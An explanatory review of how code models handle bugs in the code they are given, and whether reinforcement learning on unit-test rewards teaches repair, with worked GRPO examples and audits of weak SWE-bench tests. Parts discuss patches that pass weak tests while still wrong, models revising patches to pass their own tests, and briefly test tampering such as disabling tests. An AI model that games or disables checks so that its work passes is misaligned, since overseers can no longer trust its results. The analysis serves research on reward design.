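# Whether reinforcement learning on unit-test rewards makes models repair rather than imitate flawed code

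## What can a model do with flawed code, and what is training on test results?

Language models that write software usually start from code a programmer gives them, such as a half-written function or a project of many thousands of lines, and some of that code is wrong. Early code models tended to carry such mistakes into the code they wrote next. Since about 2024, developers have also trained most leading code models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For code, the reward usually depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. This training would not obviously change how a model handles existing mistakes, because it rewards a working program, and a model can produce one from flawed code in several ways.

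### One bug, five responses

Take a Python function that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The programmer has got this far:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    """Return 1 + 2 + ... + n."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
```

Python's `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so the loop leaves out the last number. This is an off-by-one error. A model that takes over here can do four different things with the code:

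| Response | What the model writes | Result of `sum_to(4)` |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | `return total` | 6 (wrong) |
| Work around | `return total + n` | 10 |
| Repair | changes the loop to `range(1, n + 1)`, then `return total` | 10 |
| Rewrite | replaces the whole body with `return n * (n + 1) // 2` | 10 |

Continuing means writing code that keeps or reproduces the flaw. A workaround leaves the bad line in place and compensates for it further down. A repair corrects the bad line and leaves the sound ones alone. A rewrite replaces much of the given code with a new solution, so an observer can't tell whether the model located the fault. For example, the formula in the last row is right whether or not the model detected that the loop stopped short.

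All of these occur in real output. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports how models completed short Python functions containing planted single-operator bugs. One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The correct version compares two positions only if they differ, but the planted bug flipped that condition, so the code compared each number only with itself. The model usually continued as if the condition were still correct. In one sample, though, it worked around the bug by adding an instruction directly under the flipped condition to skip to the next pair, so the code skipped only the self-comparisons, as it should. When a second model rewrote the most suspicious line before completion, it repaired the bug by restoring the original condition.

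The workaround is possible because unfinished code is not yet right or wrong. Dinh and colleagues therefore use the term "potential bug". The short loop in `sum_to` is a mistake if the next line is `return total` but harmless if it is `return total + n`.

A fifth option is to warn the user that the loop stops one short. The model can do this alongside any of the other four options or instead of them. Dinh and colleagues argue for a similar approach, in which a tool suggests a change where part of a draft looks unintended, rather than blindly continuing, much as code editors already flag misspellings and missing imports. The programmer may, after all, have meant the odd-looking line.

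Three of the four rows in the table give 10, but the differences between them matter to whoever maintains the code. The workaround could mislead the next person who copies the loop. The rewrite takes time to review because reviewers have to read every changed line. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effort of checking a fix therefore grows with the size of the edit, not the size of the bug.

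### Why a text predictor keeps the bug

A base model is trained only to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. This training favors correct code only to the extent that the code people publish is correct. It can lead the model to preserve a bug in at least three ways.

The most mundane possibility is that the model overlooks the flaw. `return total` is the natural next line after a correct loop, and a one-character mistake earlier in the code barely changes the prediction. The model can therefore fail without imitating bad programmers. In most of the failures that Dinh and colleagues analysed, the model's most frequent completion was the same for the correct and flawed versions of the code.

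For a model that imitates code, a flaw in the prompt is evidence about the rest of the file. Bugs cluster because the person who wrote one of them usually wrote the rest of the file too. As an invented example, suppose one file in ten comes from a careless author who gets 30% of functions wrong, and the rest come from careful authors who get 2% wrong. Before seeing any code, a good predictor would put the chance of a flaw in a function at 4.8%. After one flawed function, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to about 63%, and the expected flaw rate for the next function rises to about 20%. A model that reproduces these odds faithfully will do well on its training objective while writing about four times as many bugs after a flawed function as it would before seeing any code.

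In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) studied Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub. They predicted that Codex would complete confused code with more confused code even when it could write better, and their tests with planted bugs supported the prediction. They also considered whether the model did worse because the input was unfamiliar, but thought this was unlikely to explain much of the result, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

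A model can also reproduce a flaw from memory. Repositories keep old, buggy versions of files alongside the corrected ones, and a model may have learned the buggy version. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, completing code at a spot where programmers had once made a mistake, produced the original faulty call. This can happen even when the code in the prompt contains no mistakes. Tests at such bug-prone locations therefore measure something different from tests with planted bugs, though both count how often a model writes a flaw.

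If the model overlooks the bug, reinforcement learning would have to teach it to check the given code. If the model instead takes the bug as a cue to the quality of the file, training would have to teach it not to match the quality of its answer to that of the prompt.

### From base model to test rewards

Developers turn a base model into a coding assistant in stages. The Qwen team at Alibaba describes a typical sequence in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The model first gets more training in text prediction, on data that includes a lot of code. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it acts on a prompt instead of just continuing the text as a base model would. Reinforcement learning comes after that.

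Instruction tuning already makes repair more likely in principle, because "finish this function" can now mean "make it work as described". In practice, this depends on the example answers, especially whether any of them correct a mistake the user had not mentioned.

The reward in the last stage comes from unit tests. A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the output with the known answer, for instance `sum_to(4) == 10`. Researchers had long used tests to grade models before they used them to train models. Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with about eight tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single sampled program passes. In practice, researchers estimate it by sampling n programs for each task, counting the c that pass, and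 averaging c/n over the tasks. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval.

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The buggy loop would pass if the only test were `sum_to(0) == 0`. The workaround, the repair and the rewrite in the table return the same result for every n from zero upwards, but for n = −3 they return −3, 0 and 3 respectively. Tests that use only sensible, non-negative inputs can't distinguish them, so pass@1 can't either.

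Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a check as the training signal. The model samples several programs for a task, a sandbox runs each one against the tests, and training updates the model's weights to make the successful programs more likely and the failed ones less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, scores each program relative to the other samples for the same prompt. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied the idea to mathematics and to following instructions. The method replaces the reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, with a fixed checking function. For code, this function is the test suite, and the reward is typically just pass or fail, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

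This kind of training also produced the reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, skipped instruction tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers in the required format. For programming problems, correct meant passing a predefined set of test cases. As training went on, the answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to go back over its own steps and try alternatives, though nobody had shown it examples of self-correction. It learned to catch mistakes that it had made itself, a few lines earlier in the same chain of thought, but it might also catch other people's. That possibility is the best reason to suspect that test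 rewards might do something about bugs in general.

*CodeMidas* (2026) traces test rewards back to CodeRL, a 2022 system that combined unit-test feedback with a learned critic. Many more developers used them between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The approach spread quickly after DeepSeek's success, and the 2025 survey lists eight open code models trained with verifiable rewards. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues called reinforcement learning from unit tests the common recipe for this stage of training.

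The tasks matter as much as the reward. Some of the Qwen team's reinforcement learning used self-contained problems, from competitive programming to everyday work with software libraries, with tests that other models had written. Some used whole repositories with something broken in them. To get enough of those, the team injected bugs into working projects, kept the ones that made existing tests fail, and wrote an issue description for each, which yielded about 800,000 tasks. A model trained on these tasks sees a lot of flawed code, but each time it also sees a note saying that something is wrong.

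### Three situations that studies often mix

Readers can easily miss the difference described in that note when they compare results from separate studies. Researchers have given models flawed code in three quite different ways.

In prefix completion, the model receives the beginning of a program and can only add to the end, as with `sum_to` in an autocomplete tool, so it can't repair a bad line in the prefix. It can continue, work around the flaw, or do something drastic such as defining the function again underneath. In some of the real contest submissions that Dinh and colleagues collected, the first half would already have printed a wrong answer for certain inputs, so no continuation could have made the program correct. A low score in this setting is therefore partly due to the task. Dinh and colleagues' definition of the task, however, allows a model to change the prefix, and their results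 improved when they let a separate step do so.

Writing new code beside flawed code is a fairer test of imitation. Chen and colleagues put examples containing subtle bugs in the prompt and then asked for a different function. The old code didn't prevent the new function from being correct, so any drop in quality came from the influence of the context. However, the score only measures whether the flaws spread to the new code, so a model can get full marks without fixing or mentioning any of the existing bugs.

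A model can also be asked outright to fix a bug. Zhan and colleagues give the model a broken program and a description of what the program should do, and the model returns a corrected version. The model can edit all the code, so the question is whether it repairs the program or rewrites it. But the request gives away the most important fact, that there is a bug. It can also imply a bug where none exists. The same researchers asked models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, and the models altered many of them.

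A result in one of these situations does not settle the others. A model might repair `sum_to` every time someone asks for a fix and still write `return total` when someone asks for the next line. Chen and colleagues built their analysis of Codex around that possibility, separating what a model can do from what it does by default. Its default behavior, or disposition, is what matters to a programmer who does not know the bug is there. Failure at prefix completion also does not show that a model would copy a flaw into a function it writes from scratch.

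Reinforcement learning on repair tasks should make a model better at repairing code on request, since that is what it rewards. To test whether it also changes what the model does unprompted, researchers would need to show the same model flawed code before and after the training, without hinting that anything is wrong, and count how often it continues the code, works around the flaw, repairs it, rewrites the code or warns about the problem. Few studies have done this. Zhan and colleagues compare the same models before and after training, but they explicitly ask the models to debug. Comparing an old code model with a new reasoning model can't isolate the effect of the training, because the two also differ in size, training data and instruction tuning, any of which could explain a better result.

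## How did earlier code models respond to bugs in their prompts?

Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 measured how code models responded to unflagged bugs in their prompts. The studies tested base models, so their results provide a baseline for judging what later training changed.

### Buggy examples above a new task

Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex would write worse code after seeing buggy code. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They then tested Codex on 158 problems, using three versions of the prompt. One version began with three correctly solved examples, another with three examples whose solutions had bugs, and the third had no examples. They drew the examples at random from the 30 problems, always excluding the one being tested. Codex wrote the function, and unit tests graded it.

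A reviewer could easily miss these bugs. One function should list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The flawed solution works only when the first planet given is nearer the Sun, so it handles Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury. Another should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but one wrong letter in a variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence instead.

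Codex wrote worse code when its prompt began with three buggy worked solutions than when it began with three correct ones. Both prompts used the same format, so the format can't explain the difference. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones. In some prompts, the researchers added a comment just before the new task, asking for correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. This helped only a little, which is unsurprising for a model without instruction tuning.

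Larger models succeeded more often after both correct and buggy examples, but the improvement was smaller after buggy ones. The clean–buggy gap, the difference in success on the same tasks with sound and with flawed context, therefore grew with model size. Chen and colleagues called the shortfall misalignment, since Codex was evidently capable of writing better code.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) attribute the result to "unwanted imitation", meaning that the buggy examples led Codex to write more bugs. Their paper collects tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger, and discusses the Codex experiment as a related case from earlier work. They expect larger models to be better at predicting both the good and bad parts of their training data. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarized the Codex paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, similarly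 wrote that the gap grows because larger models are presumably better at detecting the link between earlier bugs and later ones.

The growth of the gap is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. With a single sample per problem, the smallest Codex model solved 2% of HumanEval and the largest solved 28.8%, so the smallest model's score could fall by only about two points. If buggy examples made every model fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise solve, the gap would grow from half a point for the smallest model to about seven points for the largest, even though both were equally prone to imitating bugs. Chen and colleagues published the results as a graph without exact figures, which makes the proportional loss hard to work out.

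McKenzie and colleagues report that performance on seven of their eleven main tasks began to recover in the largest of Google's PaLM models. They found it hard to predict whether unwanted imitation would reverse in the same way.

### Bugs inside the function to be finished

Dinh and colleagues built two sets of tasks with bugs inside the function that the model had to finish, whereas the bugs in the Codex experiment were in finished functions next to the new one.

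The first dataset, buggy-HumanEval, starts from reference solutions with one operator reversed, for example `+` changed to `-` or `>=` to `<`. It includes only changes that make the solution fail a test. Each solution is cut off somewhere after the changed operator, and the model is given everything above the cut. Every possible cut is used, so 107 problems yield 1,896 prompts. One problem alone yields 180, so scores are averaged within each problem first.

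The second set, buggy-FixEval, has real mistakes from programming contests. Each of its 292 pairs consists of a rejected program and the same person's later, accepted version, both cut in half. The shortened programs differ by fewer than 20 characters. One exercise asks for the plural of a noun in an invented language, which adds "es" to words ending in "s" and "s" to the rest. In the rejected program, the contestant forgot the quotation marks around "s", so the code compared the word's last letter with the variable `s`, which held the whole word.

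The researchers tested two families of open models, CodeGen and InCoder, and sampled 100 completions for each prompt. The table gives pass@1 in percent, and each model's name includes its number of parameters (M for million, B for billion). "No start" means the model got the problem description without the partial solution.

| Model | buggy-HumanEval: sound start | Flawed start | No start | buggy-FixEval: sound start | Flawed start | No start |
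|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeGen-2B | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| CodeGen-16B | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| InCoder-1B | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

In the main experiment, which left out CodeGen-16B, reversing one operator cut pass@1 on buggy-HumanEval from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. Dinh and colleagues argue that a good assistant should treat a draft as a hint about what the user wants and, at worst, discard it. All five models in the table failed by that standard, because they did worse with a flawed draft than with no draft.

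The effect of model size depends on the measure. From the smallest CodeGen model to the largest, the gap between clean and buggy prompts on buggy-HumanEval grew from 42 to 65 points, much as it had for Codex. But the larger models kept a larger share of their success. With buggy prompts, CodeGen-350M solved less than 2% of what it solved with clean ones, while CodeGen-16B solved about 6%.

The scores are so low partly because the researchers kept a bug only if it made the original ending fail. A model that wrote the usual ending would therefore fail too. Scores near zero show that the models hardly ever adjusted to the bug, not that the lines they added were bad code in themselves.

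Dinh and colleagues checked this by taking the endings CodeGen-2B had written after the flawed starts and attaching them to the correct starts. On buggy-HumanEval, 40.8% of the resulting programs passed, compared with 54.9% when the model had seen the correct start while writing. Many of the endings that failed after flawed starts would therefore have worked in a correct function. The model seems much more likely to have overlooked the bug than to have imitated a careless programmer.

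On the contest programs, however, only 4.6% of the endings passed after the same swap, against 37.8% of endings written after the sound start. If the model had simply overlooked the mistakes, its endings should have worked once the mistakes were gone. The endings may have relied on details found only in the rejected draft, such as a variable name. The model may also have written worse code because the draft was worse, as the imitation account predicts. The swap can't distinguish between these explanations, so only the artificial bugs provide good evidence that the model simply overlooked mistakes.

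### Two ways to fail

Dinh and colleagues inspected CodeGen-2B's failures on buggy-HumanEval and found that in 90% of cases the model did not react to the bug. Its most frequent completion was the same as it had been without the bug, perhaps because the model fell back on patterns common in its training data.

In other cases the model reacted but did not get past the bug. One function reads a list of deposits and withdrawals and should return `True` if the balance ever falls below zero. The bug turned the test `if balance < 0:` into `if balance >= 0:`. CodeGen-2B wrote a different ending from its usual one, and the function was still wrong. A short workaround would have been enough:

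```python
        if balance >= 0:      # the reversed test
            continue
        return True
    return False
```

Here the loop continues as long as the balance is fine and returns `True` as soon as it isn't. Dinh and colleagues think models rarely produce such endings because good code rarely contains them, which leaves few examples to learn from. A programmer who noticed the reversed test would correct it rather than write around it. The models did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line of the prompt, perhaps because a mistake is easier to compensate for before other code depends on it.

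### Adding a separate repair step

Dinh and colleagues also tried three ways of helping the models without training them further. The simplest was to delete the draft and start again from the problem description. The second was to let the model finish the program and then pass it to RealiT, a model trained to repair code. The third was to find the most suspicious line in the draft and have InCoder-6B rewrite it before the model continued.

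On buggy-HumanEval, deleting the draft raised CodeGen-2B's pass@1 from 3.1% to 9.3%, repairing the finished program with RealiT raised it to 23.6%, and rewriting the suspicious line before completion raised it to 24.9%. All three scores were far below the 54.9% the model reached when the draft had no bugs. RealiT was designed to fix slips such as wrong operators, so it was well suited to the benchmark's artificial bugs. On the contest programs, it barely helped CodeGen-2B (4.7%, against 4.3% with no help), and deleting the draft worked best (8.6%).

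The method for finding the suspicious line uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of the draft. If the draft contains `==` where the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 and gives `!=` a probability of 0.95, the difference of 0.94 marks the line as suspicious. The line with the largest difference contained the bug in about 82% of the buggy-HumanEval prompts and 53% of the contest programs. A text predictor's probabilities thus contain a usable signal of where a bug is, which later training would not have to create, even though such models almost never act on it when they complete the code.

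Surprising code is not always wrong, though, and the repair steps made results worse when the initial code was correct. On HumanEval problems that started with correct partial code, rewriting the most suspicious line lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 49.6%. Running the finished program through RealiT instead lowered it to 27.7%. A programmer who mostly writes correct code could lose more from such a tool than they gain.

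### Old mistakes without a bug in the prompt

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested models at bug-prone locations, where the code in the prompt can be correct. They used a public collection of one-statement bugs in Java projects and the fixes developers later made. Such bugs are easy to fix but hard to spot. They occur about once in every 1,600 lines, and those in this collection went unfixed for around 240 days.

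After removing duplicates and cases where other code had also changed, the researchers had 16,899 bugs. They gave each model the code that came before the faulty statement and checked whether its continuation matched the bug or the fix. Davinci, the larger of two Codex models, reproduced the known bug almost twice as often as it wrote the known fix (4,452 times versus 2,267). The other 10,180 continuations matched neither. The researchers read a sample of 401 of those and judged about 90% of them wrong.

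The ratio shows that Codex often made the same mistakes as people in the same places. It does not mean that Codex wrote two bugs for every correct line in general, because the collection contains only places where a person had gone wrong and omits the far more numerous places where the obvious next line is correct.

Memorization probably explains part of this, because a bug that survives for months is more likely to end up in the training data. The bugs that Davinci reproduced had typically taken developers 265 commits (saved changes to the project) to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), a later study of one-statement bugs, found that exposure to a bug in training strongly increased the models' tendency to write it, while exposure to the fix only weakly encouraged the correct version. The models favored bugs even though their training data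 contained more fixes overall.

Larger models did better on this test within some families. In CodeGen, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the largest. But Davinci, probably the largest model in the study, did about as badly as the smallest CodeGen model.

Jesse and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. They had another model write a comment above the statement, based on either the corrected or the faulty line. In separate runs, they told Codex that there was a bug at this point, or gave it the bug and its fix.

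| Prompt for Davinci | Known bugs written | Known fixes written | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Comment based on the corrected line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Comment based on the faulty line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| Hint that there is a bug | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| The bug and its fix | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |

The comments raised the ratio of fixes to bugs, even when they described the faulty line, so Jesse and colleagues recommend commenting code. But a comment based on the corrected line reveals part of the answer, and every addition to the prompt also increased the number of known bugs that Codex wrote. In the last row, where the prompt included both the bug and the fix, Davinci still wrote the bug slightly more often than the fix. For a base model, mentioning a bug seems to act partly as a prompt to write it.

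### Did instruction tuning change the pattern?

By 2024, most people who coded with a language model used an instruction-tuned one. It is unclear whether this tuning alone made models less likely to imitate bugs in their prompts, because there seem to be no good measurements from that period. The available studies measured how well models fixed bugs when asked to.

The most useful study is *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In its benchmark, HumanEvalFix, models must fix a bug planted in each of the 164 HumanEval solutions, in six programming languages, with the function's unit tests in the prompt. StarCoder, an open base model, fixed 8.7% of the Python functions, and OctoCoder, an instruction-tuned version of it, fixed 30.4%. Instruction tuning raised the score for writing functions from a description much less, from 33.6% to 46.2%.

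The gain depended on the examples used for tuning. Many of OctoCoder's examples were real changes to software projects, with the programmer's note about each change used as the instruction. About a fifth of these changes were bug fixes. Tuning StarCoder on general conversations alone produced a much lower repair score. Instruction tuning thus taught repair mainly when the examples contained repairs, and in those examples the instruction described the change to make.

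Part of the gain may just reflect a better understanding of the request. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) points out that most base models do poorly on HumanEvalFix because it is not a completion task. To test their own base model, the StarCoder 2 developers formatted the request as a GitHub discussion, with the broken function in a post that had 100 upvotes. A base model's low score on a test like HumanEvalFix is therefore weak evidence that it cannot detect the bug.

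Even with instruction tuning, models often returned the buggy function unchanged. GPT-4 fixed 47.0% of the Python functions, although it could write 86.6% of them correctly from a description, and it sometimes introduced new bugs. A model that leaves a bug in place when asked to fix it is unlikely to repair the same bug unprompted, so instruction tuning probably hadn't solved the problem by 2023, though these results don't measure how much it had helped.

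There is some evidence from outside programming that tuning can make models correct more mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues describe a task in which a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including any spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake against instructions, and this trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters. However, repeating a sentence requires the model to write the flawed word again, which gives it a chance to fix the word, whereas a model completing a function never has to rewrite the faulty line.

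StarCoder and OctoCoder would have been a good pair for answering the question. Researchers could have given both models the buggy examples from the Codex experiment, or the flawed starts from buggy-HumanEval, without mentioning a bug. *OctoPack* doesn't include such a test, because its flawed code always comes with a request to fix it.

Chen and colleagues suggested several remedies in 2021, including removing buggy code from the training data and labeling that data by quality. They also proposed reinforcement learning in which people judge whether the code is correct and helpful, with the help of automated tests. The unit-test rewards that later became common rely on tests without human judges.

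## Which flaws does a unit-test reward teach a model to repair?

A flaw in the given code affects a unit-test reward only if it changes a test result.

### Eight attempts at the same bug

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

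$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the line that fixed the problem gets no more credit than the lines around it.

Suppose a model receives the `sum_to` function whose loop stops one number short, and is free to return the whole function. The reward is 1 if the result passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Of eight samples, two continue the bug and fail, one repairs the loop and passes, and five rewrite the function and pass. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are:

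- (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58 for each sample that passes
- (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73 for each sample that fails

The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance gives +0.54 and −1.62.

The training strongly discourages continuing the bug, but it rewards the repair and the rewrites equally, and it would reward a workaround just as much. Zhan and colleagues note more generally that this reward is constant among passing samples, so it can't favor a small edit over a large one. A model that pointed out the odd loop and waited for an answer, without writing any code, would get −1.73, the same as a model that continued the bug.

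Training can shift the balance between repairs and rewrites even when both receive equal advantages. Consider a much simpler model that only chooses among the three responses, with one adjustable score for each. The update to each score is proportional to the summed advantages of the samples that used that response: −3.46 for continuing, +0.58 for repairing and +2.89 for rewriting. With a step size of 0.1, the odds of a rewrite over a repair rise from 5 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because a real model's responses share billions of weights, but it suggests that the reward strengthens whichever successful response was already more common. If five samples had repaired the loop and one had rewritten it, the same update would have raised the odds of a repair over a rewrite.

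Training also reinforces a passing sample more strongly when passes are rarer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, a passing sample's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. If only one of the eight samples had passed, its advantage would be +2.65, whether the model had worked out the fault or passed by luck.

### When the reward says nothing about the bug, or the wrong thing

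The example assumed that the tests catch the bug and that the model can repair it. The table uses the same eight samples but changes those assumptions.

| Situation | Samples that pass | Continue | Repair | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests catch the bug | Repair and rewrites | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| The tests miss the bug | All eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model can neither edit the flawed lines nor work around them | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
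| The tests expect the flawed result | Those that continue | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the only test is `sum_to(0) == 0`, all eight samples pass. Every reward equals the average, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). The prompt contributes nothing to learning, apart from the penalty that some versions of GRPO apply when a model drifts from its starting point. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, a GRPO variant that detects groups with identical rewards and resamples them. This makes training more efficient, but prompts with bugs that the tests never catch tend to drop out of training.

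Real groups are often less tidy. Suppose the tests miss the loop error, but one of the five rewrites fails because of a typing mistake. The seven other samples each get an advantage of +0.38, including the two that continued the bug. Training therefore teaches the model to avoid the typing mistake but also makes the faulty loop slightly more likely.

All eight samples can also fail. This happens when the model can only add to the end of a program whose first half has already printed a wrong answer, as in some of the contest programs that Dinh and colleagues collected. It also happens when a bug is too hard for the model. CodeGen-2B solved 3.1% of the flawed starts in buggy-HumanEval. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a group of eight samples would contain at least one success only about 22% of the time. The true share would be lower, because successes cluster on the easier prompts.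 *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, since GRPO learns only from prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If the model never repairs a certain kind of flaw, GRPO has no successful repairs of that kind to reinforce.

The worst case is a test suite that requires the flawed output. Programmers sometimes write tests by recording the code's current output, which for the faulty loop would produce the test `sum_to(4) == 6`. The two samples that continue the bug then get +1.73, and the repair and all five rewrites get −0.58. It is hard to say how often training sets contain such tests, but tests that reject correct code for other reasons are well documented.

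Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, and especially from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human reviewers screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. In 35.5% of these, the tests enforced details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test file imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed. The audit covered only hard tasks, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark.

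Tests written by models can be worse. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write tests for SWE-bench Verified issues. Before special training, the model produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix for only 22.2% of the issues. Developers need a known good solution before they can filter out tests that reject it.

### How often real tests miss faults

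Researchers who study automatic program repair knew about weak tests long before language models wrote patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests, and an "overfitting patch" if it passes but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces both terms to papers that two research groups published in 2015. Tests for language models had the same problem. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval and a similar set of short problems with 80 times as many tests, because the original ones let wrong programs pass.

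Later audits measured the problem in larger projects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and found differences in 29.6% of cases. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. If that sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong in ways that manual inspection could establish.

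One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a two-dimensional point with real coordinates raised an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The developers changed the check to reject only coordinates whose imaginary part was not zero. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, so it would have earned the full reward in training.

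*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests by using a language model to write tests for code that the original ones had not reached, then to invent subtly wrong patches and write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stricter tests can also reject good code, so the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and corrected the new tests in 53 of them.

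Test quality matters even more when a system uses tests to improve its patches. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had two models write patches for issues and tests based on the issue descriptions. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers let Claude revise its failing patches against its own tests, another 22 passed, but 14 of those were still wrong. The researchers didn't update the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show what training would do, but it does show that patches revised to pass a weak test can be much less reliable than patches that passed it initially.

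These percentages should not be averaged, because each study used different patches and a different standard of correctness. In all of them, a noticeable minority of passing patches were wrong, and newer benchmarks have not fixed this problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken in some way. Human reviewers named tests with too little coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while an automated review with a final human check put the figure at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

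This evidence comes from benchmarks, and the tests that developers use in training could be better or worse. If they were about as good as SWE-bench Verified's, roughly one of the six passing samples in the worked example would be wrong and still get +0.58. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Deliberate tampering, such as disabling the tests, is a separate problem.

### Flaws that functional tests rarely catch

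Tests miss some kinds of mistakes more than others. Yu and colleagues examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Off-by-one errors, like the one in `sum_to`, made up 1%. The researchers conclude that current models have largely mastered surface-level correctness. But the original tests may also be good at catching simple slips, which would keep those slips out of the sample. Either way, the one-operator bugs that researchers often plant are a poor match for the flaws that survive testing.

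Some flaws survive testing because they affect only rare inputs. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, ten tests on ordinary inputs have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Programmers improve those odds by choosing unusual inputs, but they can only choose the ones they think of. In a task from the web framework Django, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. Every test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would have failed on a password stored as a number.

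A model that writes its own tests can miss the same case in both the code and the tests. Tao and colleagues describe a model that overlooks empty lists, fixes the function for non-empty lists, and then writes a test that uses only those, so the test passes and the original bug remains.

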